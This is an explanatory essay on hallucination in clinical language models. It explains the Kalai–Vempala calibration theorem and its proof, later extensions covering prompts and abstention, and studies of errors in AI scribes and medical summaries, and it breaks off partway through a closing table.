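# Hallucination in clinical language models: what the calibration theorem proves and what medical error rates show

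## What hallucination and calibration mean in clinical language models

Hospitals and clinics have begun to use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to answer medical questions, summarise patients' records and draft consultation notes. The text is fluent whether or not it is correct, and some of it contains hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or that the source given to the model does not support. An invented allergy, for example, can carry over from one note to the next and then affect a prescription.

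Researchers have studied these errors mathematically as well as in clinics. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a model whose probabilities match the text it learned from must state some falsehoods about facts it cannot infer. Calibrated models can exist, although some readers take the title to mean that they cannot. Researchers use "calibrated" and "hallucinate" in several senses, so both words need defining before we can judge whether the theorem explains the errors seen in clinics and whether clinics can avoid the falsehoods it predicts.

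### Models and their training

In the mathematical sense a language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible string of words (strictly, of tokens, which are words or pieces of words). The probability of a whole document is a product of next-word probabilities:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁)

Because of this identity, the same model can predict the next word of something a person is writing or generate new text by drawing one word after another. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. For a phone keyboard, "sandwich" and "salad" are both good suggestions after "tuna". But a program that composes such sentences from likely words will nearly always produce false ones. Similarly, "the patient started on 5 mg of" has many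 likely continuations, but at most one is true for any particular patient.

Developers train these models in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model that gives high probability to a very large body of text. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log P over real text, which penalises the model for giving low probability to something a person actually wrote. Pretraining therefore favours true statements only to the extent that the text is true. The second stage, post-training, uses human or automated feedback to train the base model to follow instructions, answer questions and sometimes abstain, for example with "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of this stage as a shift away from autocomplete, towards a model that does not output confident falsehoods. It adds that most of the tests developers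 use to judge progress give no credit for "I don't know". Clinicians almost always use post-trained models, but the theorem applies most directly to base models.

### Three clinical tasks

In medical question answering, the model has to supply medical knowledge from its training. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) gives a typical case in which a woman 28 weeks pregnant comes to an emergency department with fever, and her doctors suspect Lyme disease. Asked for the next best step, the model recommended tetracycline instead of amoxicillin, which treats Lyme disease and is safe in pregnancy. The question doesn't contain the information needed to check the model's answer, so a reader who doubts it has to look elsewhere.

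A model that summarises records works from a document. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave two models emergency doctors' notes, typically about 800 words long, and asked for a discharge summary that added nothing to the notes. Summaries from GPT-4, the better of the two, were typically about 235 words long. The patient's next clinician uses such a summary to learn what happened in the emergency department, but busy doctors often finish it late or never.

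The last task is drafting a note from a consultation. An AI scribe is software that transcribes the conversation and then turns the transcript into a clinical note. Many notes follow the SOAP format: what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. The transcript should be faithful to what people said. *For the record*, a review of this technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that turning the transcript into a record takes judgment, because someone or something must decide what the note can safely leave out. Errors can enter at either step. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* reproduces a transcript containing "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a nonexistent drug that the speaker never mentioned.

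### Hallucination and omission

An invented consultation illustrates the terms. A woman tells her doctor that she has had a cough for three weeks, that she coughed up blood once, and that she takes ramipril for her blood pressure. Nobody mentions fever. The scribe drafts: "Three-week cough, no fever, on ramipril."

"No fever" is a closed-domain hallucination, a statement that the supplied source does not support. It may well be true of her, but it is still an error in the note, because the next doctor will assume that somebody asked. The missing mention of blood is an omission, which is clinically relevant information that is in the source but not in the output. If the doctor asks a chatbot how often ramipril causes a cough, and the reply cites a trial, with a name and a year, that nobody ran, that is an open-domain hallucination, a false statement about the world made from what the model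 learned in training. A reviewer can catch "no fever" by reading the transcript, but can't tell from a transcript that the trial is invented.

Kalai and Vempala use the terms "open-domain" and "closed-domain". Many other authors use "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", but not always with the same meanings. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. Earlier research on summarisation used "intrinsic" for output that contradicted the source and "extrinsic" for output that added something to it. "No fever" is therefore extrinsic in the older usage but intrinsic for Bang and colleagues, who count anything the input does not support as intrinsic.

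Researchers also disagree about whether every falsehood counts as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which says, a year or so later, that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. They call this a failure of factuality and not a hallucination, because the outdated answer agrees with the training data. The medical counterpart is a superseded guideline, and *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* does count outdated references. Its definition covers false statements, faulty logic and claims that lack good clinical evidence, as long as the error could change a clinical decision. The wider definition seems right for clinical purposes, since outdated advice can still put a patient on the wrong drug. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition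 is a Way Forward*, would limit the term to errors delivered without appropriate qualification. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses it as an umbrella term that includes even a failure to follow instructions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that, with usage this loose, a comparison between two benchmarks is partly a comparison between two definitions.

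What counts as a hallucination in a note or summary depends largely on the review standard, the rule a reviewer uses to decide that something is an error. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had two doctors compare each sentence of a drafted note with the transcript. They counted a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it, and called it "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Williams and colleagues called an error an inaccuracy if the summary got wrong something that was correct in the original note, and a hallucination only if the original held no correct value. One summary gave a positive result for a bedside examination that the doctor had recorded as negative, which made it an inaccuracy. Another listed follow-up with rheumatology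 and neurology that was not in the original note, which made it a hallucination. Asgari and colleagues would have counted both as hallucinations.

Inferences are the hardest case to classify. Suppose a patient describes burning pain after meals that wakes him at night, and says he has taken ibuprofen daily on an empty stomach for six months. The doctor never says "peptic ulcer", but the model's draft lists it as a working diagnosis. Some studies count any unstated inference as a hallucination. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, uses a looser rule and does not count anything that the reference text entails. Even under that rule, it is unclear whether the diagnosis is a hallucination, because an ulcer does not strictly follow from what the patient describes.

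*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) goes further and accepts any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It sorts claims into tiers, accepting direct statements, paraphrases and inferences, and rejecting "speculated overreach" and contradictions. When an automated judge scored the same notes under a literal rule and under the paper's own rule, the literal rule gave a hallucination rate almost four times as high. The paper comes from the research group at Augnito, the company its authors work for. Its tiers also overlap, since its example of overreach, a family history of diabetes in the note of a patient who reported no family history, is a plain contradiction. Still, the ulcer case is a fair one, and a rule that forbids it would also forbid much of what doctors write.

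### Calibration

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave the definition of calibration that later authors build on. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same agreement holds for every other percentage the forecaster uses. This is a modest standard, since Kalai and Vempala note that a forecaster who gives the yearly average as the chance of rain every day also meets it.

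When the forecaster is a language model, "calibrated" can refer to three different things.

The simplest kind of calibration concerns the next word. When a calibrated model gives a word a 30% chance of coming next, that word comes next 30% of the time. This has little to do with truth. Kalai and Vempala point to the old trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it. These models were naturally calibrated in this sense, but hallucination was hardly a problem for them because most of their output was gibberish.

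Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns the calibration of generated statements, meaning the pieces of information a text conveys, regardless of wording. Let g(y) be the probability that the model generates statement y, and p(y) the probability of y in the source of the training text. The model is calibrated if, for every value z, the statements with g(y) = z have an average p(y) of z. Suppose the model generates each of a thousand statements with probability one in a million. Calibration requires that together they make up one thousandth of what the source produces. It doesn't constrain the individual statements, so half of them could be false and never occur in the source, as long as the other half occur there twice as often as the model generates them. Even a model that generates every conceivable statement equally often is perfectly calibrated, though nearly everything it generates is false.

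The remaining sense, confidence in an answer, is closest to what a doctor would want. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure it by asking a model the same question many times and grouping the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. If seven replies in ten recommend amoxicillin, the confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated if its most common answer is right 70% of the time over all the questions on which it has 70% confidence. This definition compares the model's confidence with how often its answers are correct, whereas Kalai and Vempala's compares the model's probabilities with the frequency of statements in a body of text. Good results on one kind of calibration therefore do not establish another. For multiple-choice questions,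 confidence in the wording and confidence in the answer are the same, since the whole reply is a single letter.

Well-calibrated confidence scores may still be useless for finding errors. Yona and colleagues give the example of a system that attaches a score of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor with a hundred of its answers, forty of them wrong, cannot tell from the scores which forty to check. The system lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1.0. The constant score ties every time, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

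A second system is also right 60% of the time, and it gives half its answers a score of 0.9 and the other half a score of 0.3. If 90% of the answers scored 0.9 and 30% of those scored 0.3 are right, this system is exactly as well calibrated as the other. Its AUROC is about 0.81, and a doctor who checks only the low-scoring half will find 35 of the 40 errors in every 100 answers.

### Why calibrated generation is possible

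Calibrated models are possible under these definitions. A model that generates every statement equally often is calibrated, though useless. A model that reproduced its source distribution exactly would also be calibrated, and it would never hallucinate if the source contained only truths. Developers cannot build this second model because they have only a finite sample of the source. The theorem describes how a calibrated model trained on such a sample handles arbitrary facts, which are facts that nobody can infer from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday.

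Not every system has to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues describe a system that makes no false statements. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system is uncalibrated as a model of language, since people write about far more than its database holds.

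The idea that hallucination is inevitable also appears in the clinical literature. Asgari and colleagues wrote that their study supported the view that hallucinations and omissions "may be intrinsic theoretical properties of current LLMs". An error count cannot support that view, because the same count could come from unavoidable errors or from errors that a better prompt would remove. In their own experiments, changing the instructions changed the counts considerably. The setting of an AI scribe also differs from the theorem's, because developers have post-trained the model and the facts it needs are in the transcript.

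## The proof that a calibrated model must state some falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala prove that falsehoods make up a substantial and predictable share of what a calibrated model generates. This is a stronger result than showing that the model will eventually generate a falsehood, which is true of any model that gives every string of words at least a little probability. The size of the share matters because a model that generated one false sentence in a trillion would do almost no harm.

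The setting is deliberately favorable to the model. The training data contain no errors, the world never changes, and the model generates documents without a prompt, so a misleading question can't cause an error. The proof holds for any procedure that turns a set of training documents into a probability distribution over documents, regardless of the model's architecture or whether it produces text one word at a time.

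### Factoids and the assumptions about them

Kalai and Vempala use "factoid" for an arbitrary, plausible piece of information that may be true or false. Suppose a model learns from a million reports of rare medical cases, and each report conveys one factoid, such as "a 43-year-old baker in Ghent lost her hearing nine days after her first dose of drug X". Nobody can tell from the other reports whether this patient existed. Changing her age, her city or the number of days would leave the sentence just as plausible but almost certainly false.

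Let Y be the set of all such factoids. The facts, F, are the factoids that the source of the training text can produce, and the hallucinations, H, are all the others. Truth here means only belonging to the source. Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation* that, by this definition, a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain.

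The training data are only a sample of the source. O is the set of factoids that appear in the sample, and U is the set of unseen ones, which are the rest of Y. Every hallucination is in U, because the source contains no falsehoods. But U also contains some facts, which are the genuine cases whose reports were not sampled.

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Each document conveys at most one factoid. This mainly keeps the notation simple.
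- The training documents are independent random draws from the source, and everything in the source is true.
- Falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. In symbols, |F| ≤ e^(−s)|H| for some number s, so if e^(−s) is one in a million, there are at least a million falsehoods for every fact.
- Given the training data, all unseen factoids are alike. Each is equally likely to be a fact, and each has the same expected probability in the source. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

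They describe regularity as the most important of the four. Regularity only makes sense if the facts are uncertain, so they treat the source itself as random. In one of their examples, a random subset of the factoids are facts, ranked in random order. The top-ranked facts appear often and most of the others rarely. Someone who had read all the training data from such a source would know many facts but could not tell which of the remaining factoids were facts.

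### Calibration as averaging

The theorem concerns the calibration of generated statements, which compares the model's distribution g with the source's distribution p. Kalai and Vempala define it formally through an operation they call coarsening. To coarsen p, we sort the factoids into groups and replace each factoid's probability with the average for its group:

p^Π(y) = p(B) / |B|

Here Π is the grouping, B is the group that contains y, and |B| is the number of factoids in B. The model is calibrated if g equals some coarsening of p. This definition is equivalent to the earlier one but easier to use in a proof.

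A world with only four factoids is enough to see how this works.

| Factoid | True? | Source, p | Calibrated model | Miscalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | yes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | no | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The calibrated model gives factoids 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 0.2 each, their average probability in the source. It therefore generates a falsehood a fifth of the time, even though the source never does. The miscalibrated model gives factoid 1 a higher probability and generates the falsehood half as often.

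Miscalibration measures how far a model is from this ideal. We group the factoids by the probability the model gives them, coarsen p accordingly, and take the total-variation distance between the result and g. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set. For the miscalibrated model it is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.3. In a real model, few factoids have exactly the same probability, so Kalai and Vempala sort them by g and divide the list into bins that each hold roughly an equal share of what the model generates. The theorem holds for any number of bins.

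### Estimating what the training data missed

The hallucination rate depends on the missing mass, p(U), which is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source was never seen in training. Nobody can measure it directly, since that would require a list of the facts missing from the training sample. But Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate it from the sample, which Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the sample divided by the size of the sample.

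The singleton rate is the share of the million reports whose fact appears in none of the other 999,999. A new report from the same source is in almost the same position, so the chance that its fact is missing from the training data is about equal to the singleton rate. If 200,000 of the million reports describe a case that no other report describes, about one new report in five should describe a case that is not in the training data.

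The estimate is accurate whatever the distribution of facts. On average, the singleton rate exceeds the missing mass by no more than 1/n, where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the two differ by at most about 0.007 at least 99% of the time.

### The lower bound

Corollary 1 of Kalai and Vempala states that, for any training procedure and with probability at least 1 − δ,

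g(H) ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The left side is the hallucination rate, the probability that the model generates a falsehood. On the right, δ is the chance of failure we accept. The term in e^(−s) allows for unseen factoids that happen to be true, and the last term allows for sampling error in the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose that the case reports have a singleton rate of 0.20, that the model's miscalibration is 0.02, that there are a million falsehoods for every fact, and that we want 99% certainty, so δ = 0.01. Then

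g(H) ≥ 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 ≈ 0.174

We should expect at least about 170 of every thousand case reports that this model generates unprompted to be false, even though it learned from a million true ones. The two correction terms are small here, so the bound is close to the singleton rate minus the miscalibration.

The inequality also implies that a model generating no false case reports would need a miscalibration of at least 0.19. A developer can therefore trade calibration for accuracy, most obviously by having the model abstain.

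More training data shrinks the last term but may not lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural distributions, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the sample grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training data, which turns some repeated facts into singletons.

The bound can be applied separately to different types of fact, with slightly larger corrections. For posts about what somebody had for lunch, Kalai and Vempala suppose that half the facts are singletons, so about half the lunches a calibrated model describes would be invented. Most references to published papers, however, appear many times, because authors and publishers want people to find their papers, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be to blame instead. The theorem is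 therefore a poor explanation for invented citations in medical answers, which are among the best-known hallucinations.

This result depends heavily on Corollary 1's two regularity assumptions, that unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and that they have equal expected probability in the source. If only the first holds, Corollary 2 multiplies the term in e^(−s) by n. In our example that term grows from 0.0003 to 300, which makes the bound useless. Bringing the term down to 0.01 would take about thirty billion falsehoods per fact, which may not be absurd given how many ages, cities, drugs and intervals can be combined. Das and Srivastava note that Corollary 2 on its own might suggest that a big enough corpus eliminates hallucination. Corollary 1 rules this out when both assumptions hold, and they have since proved a weaker bound that needs only the first.

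Kalai and Vempala also allow for milder failures of regularity. If no unseen factoid is more than r times as likely as the average one, both in its chance of being true and in its expected probability, the term in e^(−s) grows by a factor of r. Some unseen medical cases are surely more likely than others. For example, deafness after an antibiotic known to damage the ear is far more believable than deafness after a vitamin tablet. In our example, the bound falls as r grows, but it reaches zero only when r is about 580.

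### How the proof works

A trained model depends only on its training data. The facts exist before the training data are sampled, but the proof reverses this order. It first fixes the training data, and therefore the model, then draws the facts at random from all the possibilities consistent with the training data. Reversing the order does not change the joint probabilities, but it makes clear that the model's probabilities for unseen factoids cannot depend on which of them are true.

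The argument then takes three steps.

1. Calibration ties the model to the coarsened source. By the definition of total-variation distance, the probability that the model gives to U is at least the coarsened source's probability for U, minus the miscalibration.

2. The coarsened source gives U nearly its full missing mass. Some may leak away, because a group that contains both observed and unseen factoids can pass probability from the unseen to the observed when we average. But each unseen factoid has an expected probability of at most 1/|U|, so the expected leak is at most |O|/|U|. This is at most e^(−s), since the observed factoids are all facts and the unseen ones include every falsehood.

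3. Almost none of what the model generates from U is true. Each unseen factoid has the same chance of being a fact, and since facts are so rare this chance is at most e^(−s). However the model spreads its probability over U, the expected amount that falls on facts is therefore no more than e^(−s).

Together, these results show that the hallucination rate falls short of the missing mass minus the miscalibration by at most 2e^(−s) on average. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k, so the shortfall exceeds 3e^(−s)/δ with probability at most 2δ/3. The remaining δ/3 of the failure probability allows for error in replacing the missing mass with the singleton rate.

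Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the last of the three steps leaves essentially no probability for true statements outside the training data, so under these assumptions no learning algorithm could make a discovery. This is reasonable for the baker in Ghent but much less so for science, where the existing data make some untested hypotheses likelier than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop regularity for those hypotheses.

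### Why the floor cannot be much higher

Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate, so the general bound cannot be raised much above that rate. Their procedure memorises the training facts, computes the singleton rate, and divides that much probability evenly among all unseen factoids. It divides the remaining probability evenly among all observed ones.

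Such a model uses at most two different probabilities, one for observed factoids and one for unseen ones, so its miscalibration is no larger than the error in the Good–Turing estimate. For a million documents, that error is at most about 0.007 with 99% probability. The model's hallucination rate can't exceed the singleton rate, because it generates unseen factoids at that rate. For the case reports, the upper and lower bounds put its hallucination rate between about 0.186 and 0.20.

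This model ignores how common each fact is, and Kalai and Vempala concede that it is neither efficient nor a good language model. But it shows that calibration alone does not require a rate of falsehoods above the missing mass. If a calibrated model hallucinates much more often than the singleton rate, something else must be causing the excess.

### From judging text to generating it

The 2024 proof covers models used without a prompt, which is seldom how people use them, and it does not allow the answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to cover both prompts and that answer. They begin with a different problem, which they call Is-It-Valid, of deciding whether a plausible string of text is valid or an error.

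Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of errors. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, which contains only valid text, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It accepts a string as valid if it gives that string a probability greater than 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of test strings that this classifier gets wrong, and err the probability that the same model generates an error. Then

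err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is a kind of miscalibration, not the accepted chance of failure it was in Corollary 1. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold 1/|E| and the share of training text that does.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error. Each such error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so these errors are at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. The second is rejecting valid text. Twice the rate of these mistakes equals the share of training text below the threshold, and the share of the model's output below the threshold is at least that large, minus δ. Little of this low-probability output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid strings and each has a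 probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

When validity is easy to learn, as with spelling, err_iiv is close to zero and the lower bound on the model's error rate is trivial. For the birthdays of people missing from the training data, no classifier can do better than chance, so err_iiv is close to one half. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small and a calibrated model's error rate is close to 1.

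The argument does not depend on facts being arbitrary, so it also applies to models that are inadequate for the task. Kalai and colleagues use two sentences, one about a woman and one about a man, who each lose their temper and are "completely out of" their mind. In both cases, a trigram model predicts the next word from only "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It must get at least half of these endings wrong, however much text it trains on.

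A related theorem covers multiple-choice questions with exactly one right option and no way to abstain, and its bound has no calibration term. With four options, the model's error rate is at least 1.5 times the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any setting of its parameters, with any threshold, could achieve. If that lowest error is one half, the model gets at least 75% of the questions wrong, and random guessing would also get 75% wrong on average.

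### Prompts and "I don't know"

To extend the proof to prompts, Kalai and colleagues give each prompt c its own set of valid responses V_c and its own set of errors E_c. The inequality keeps its form, except that the size of the largest V_c divided by the size of the smallest E_c replaces |V|/|E|. The proof assumes that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but unfamiliar prompts would probably cause more errors.

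They then apply this to arbitrary facts. Each prompt has one right answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of all the other prompts. The training text sometimes gives this answer and otherwise says "I don't know", which always counts as valid. A singleton is now a prompt that appears exactly once in the training data with an actual answer. With N training examples, and with probability at least 99%,

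err ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, and δ is again the miscalibration at a single threshold. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data are singletons, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A calibrated model must still err even if it is free to say "I don't know", because it abstains only about as often as its training text does, and people rarely write about a matter just to say that they know nothing about it. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about a model that has begun a sentence it can't truthfully finish. It could break off with "actually never mind, I have no idea", but writers almost never do this, so a model that imitates them almost never will either.

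The new theorem has a much larger allowance for sampling error than Corollary 1. The table shows the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for three sizes of training set, and the resulting bound when the singleton rate is 0.20, δ is 0.02 and each prompt has 364 wrong answers.

| Training examples, N | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.057 |
| 10 million | 0.042 | 0.133 |
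| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.169 |

With a million examples, the allowance cancels more than half of the singleton rate, while Corollary 1 subtracts only 0.006. The difference hardly matters for a web-scale corpus, but it does for a narrow type of medical fact with a million examples or fewer, where a singleton rate of 0.10 would give no bound.

The theorem also has a matching upper bound. Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient procedure for building a model that memorises every answer in the training data, abstains on each prompt exactly as often as the source does, and guesses at random when it has not seen the answer. This model has δ = 0, and with 99% probability its error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most 13/√N, or 0.013 for a million examples.

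### Why training makes a model calibrated

Except for the multiple-choice bound, these lower bounds are empty if the model is badly enough calibrated, so they bear on real models only if training tends to produce calibration. Kalai and colleagues have a simple argument that it does, at least for the single-threshold δ in their bounds. The loss that pretraining minimises is cross-entropy. Suppose that 70% of training text lies above the threshold but only 60% of the model's output does, so that δ is 0.1. Now multiply the probability of every string above the threshold by a factor k, and rescale everything so that the probabilities still add up to 1. At k = 1, the rate at which the cross-entropy changes with k is exactly

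(share of model output above the threshold) − (share of training text above the threshold)

which here is −0.1. Raising k slightly therefore reduces the loss. As long as δ is not zero, some adjustment of this kind improves the model, so a model at a local minimum of the loss has δ = 0. The model need not be anywhere near the best possible one, provided that training is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment.

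The incentive is small. In this example, setting k to its best value, about 1.56, lowers the loss by about 0.03 bits per document, while the total loss on a document may be hundreds of bits. The argument therefore depends on training being thorough enough to achieve such small reductions.

Low loss alone does not force a model to hallucinate, as an example from Kalai and Vempala shows. Any language model can be changed so that it outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves as before the rest of the time. It then hallucinates less than 1% of the time, but its loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. The changed model would be badly calibrated, though, and further training would soon remove the "yay", because shifting probability back to ordinary documents lowers the loss.

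The same idea appears in a more general form in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023). Predicting the true probabilities minimises a proper loss, such as cross-entropy. Textbook accounts infer calibration from this, but real training searches a limited family of models that probably doesn't contain the truth. Błasiok and colleagues replace the global optimum with a local condition, which holds when adjusting the model's predictions with any function from a certain smooth family would not reduce the loss by much. They prove that any predictor meeting this condition is calibrated in a suitably smooth sense, and that nearly calibrated predictors nearly meet it. They say only that well-trained neural networks "plausibly" meet the condition.

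Nakkiran and colleagues apply this reasoning to a model's confidence in its answers. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of every wording of its most probable answer to each question would reduce its loss. They prove that, for any way of grouping replies by meaning, the model's confidence is calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss.

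The rest of Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. A model generates text from left to right, so to make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it has to adjust the probabilities of its first word, before any answer has appeared. It can do this only if it can already compute how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". They conjecture that models learn the adjustment during pretraining wherever this computation is easy to learn.

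These arguments all concern pretraining. Post-training with reinforcement learning optimises a different quantity, so these arguments give no reason to expect a post-trained model to stay calibrated.

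## What the proof does not cover: abstaining, source texts and inferable facts

Medical writers sometimes cite Kalai and Vempala's theorem as a general explanation of hallucination. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, a 2024 review, calls hallucinations "a consequence of calibrated models". But it then describes the calibration of a model's confidence in its answers, whereas the theorem concerns the calibration of the statements a model generates. A model with calibrated confidence could decline to answer when its confidence is low.

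For the theorem to show that clinical models must hallucinate, the models would have to behave like base models, work from memory and state mostly arbitrary facts. Most clinical uses violate at least one of these conditions.

### Abstaining and its price

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues includes a paragraph headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". OpenAI's web summary of the work explains that "language models can abstain when uncertain". The system they describe, which has a database and a calculator, avoids errors by abstaining. It loses calibration to the training text as a result, but this is less serious than it sounds.

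Suppose the source text always gives a birthday when a prompt asks for one, and a model has memorised the answers to 80% of the prompts. It gives those answers and says "I don't know" to the other 20%, so it makes no errors. The model assigns each of these responses a probability above the theorem's threshold, but they make up only 80% of the responses in the source text, because the model assigns the unseen birthdays no probability. Its miscalibration δ is therefore 0.2, about the least the theorem allows for a model without errors.

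Yet this model is certain of every birthday it gives and is always right, so its confidence in its answers is perfectly calibrated. It has become worse only at imitating its source text, which a doctor would hardly need it to do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept this consequence in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*. They write that models should not hallucinate after post-training and should therefore be poorly calibrated.

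This shows that an error-free system can exist, but not that anyone can build a useful one. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything also never errs. A useful model has to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and the theorem does not establish how well it can do that.

### Notes and summaries

An AI scribe or summariser works from a source text that contains the facts it needs. Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no clear statistical argument" that closed-domain hallucinations must occur. If a program can verify statements against the source, it can filter out those that fail. The invented "no fever" is an easy case, because a checker can search the transcript for fever, find nothing and delete the phrase. Kalai and Vempala also note that OpenAI reported a larger reduction in closed-domain than in open-domain hallucinations for GPT-4.

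Models still make such errors, for reasons unrelated to missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The question contains everything needed to answer it, but the model processes text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to R1 being a better model for the task, since the two probably had similar training data.

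The 2025 inequality covers such errors. If a model is bad at telling faithful notes from unfaithful ones, and δ is small, it must also write some unfaithful notes. No model can tell a stranger's true birthday from a false one, but the mathematics doesn't require a model to be bad at judging whether notes are faithful. The hallucination rate in clinical notes therefore measures the product and its checks, and a company that sells an AI scribe can't use the theorem to excuse it.

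The exemption depends on being able to verify the note, and some sources make this hard. Suppose a patient with two inhalers says that she has stopped using "the inhaler", and the note names the wrong one. Nobody can find this error from the transcript alone. Kalai and colleagues call this problem latent context. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model assumes the question is about mobiles. Their definition of an error doesn't cover such cases, because it depends only on the prompt and the response.

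A transcript can also be wrong. If a note repeats a nonexistent drug from the transcript, it is faithful to its source, and only the recording can show the mistake. Filtering doesn't restore omitted facts either, and it can cause more omissions. A checker that deletes every sentence it can't confirm may delete a true one because the patient worded it unusually.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that models make good use of far less text than they can nominally accept. One reason is that training includes few very long texts, so models learn little about the later positions in them. Another is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the words it has already read. The weights must add up to 1, so the other words reduce the weight left for a relevant one. If the others all have equal scores, the relevant word's score must be higher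 by about ln n for it to get half the weight among n words. That difference is 6.7 for an 800-word emergency note and 11.5 for a 100,000-word record.

These are limits of current designs, and a checker can partly avoid them by reading a record in pieces. That works for "she had her appendix out in 2009", which a single passage can confirm. "No previous surgery" is harder to confirm because the checker has to read the entire record. A long record may also support both a statement and its opposite. If it lists a penicillin allergy in 2015 and a negative allergy test in 2022, a checker that finds only the first entry will approve a note that says the patient is allergic.

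### Which medical facts are arbitrary

When a model answers from memory, the theorem's relevance depends on the kind of fact. The table applies the theorem's assumptions to four kinds of medical fact. Its entries are inferred from those assumptions, not from measured error rates.

| Fact | In the training text | Does the lower bound apply to a base model? |
|---|---|---|
| The usual adult dose of amoxicillin | Many times | No, because almost none of these facts are singletons |
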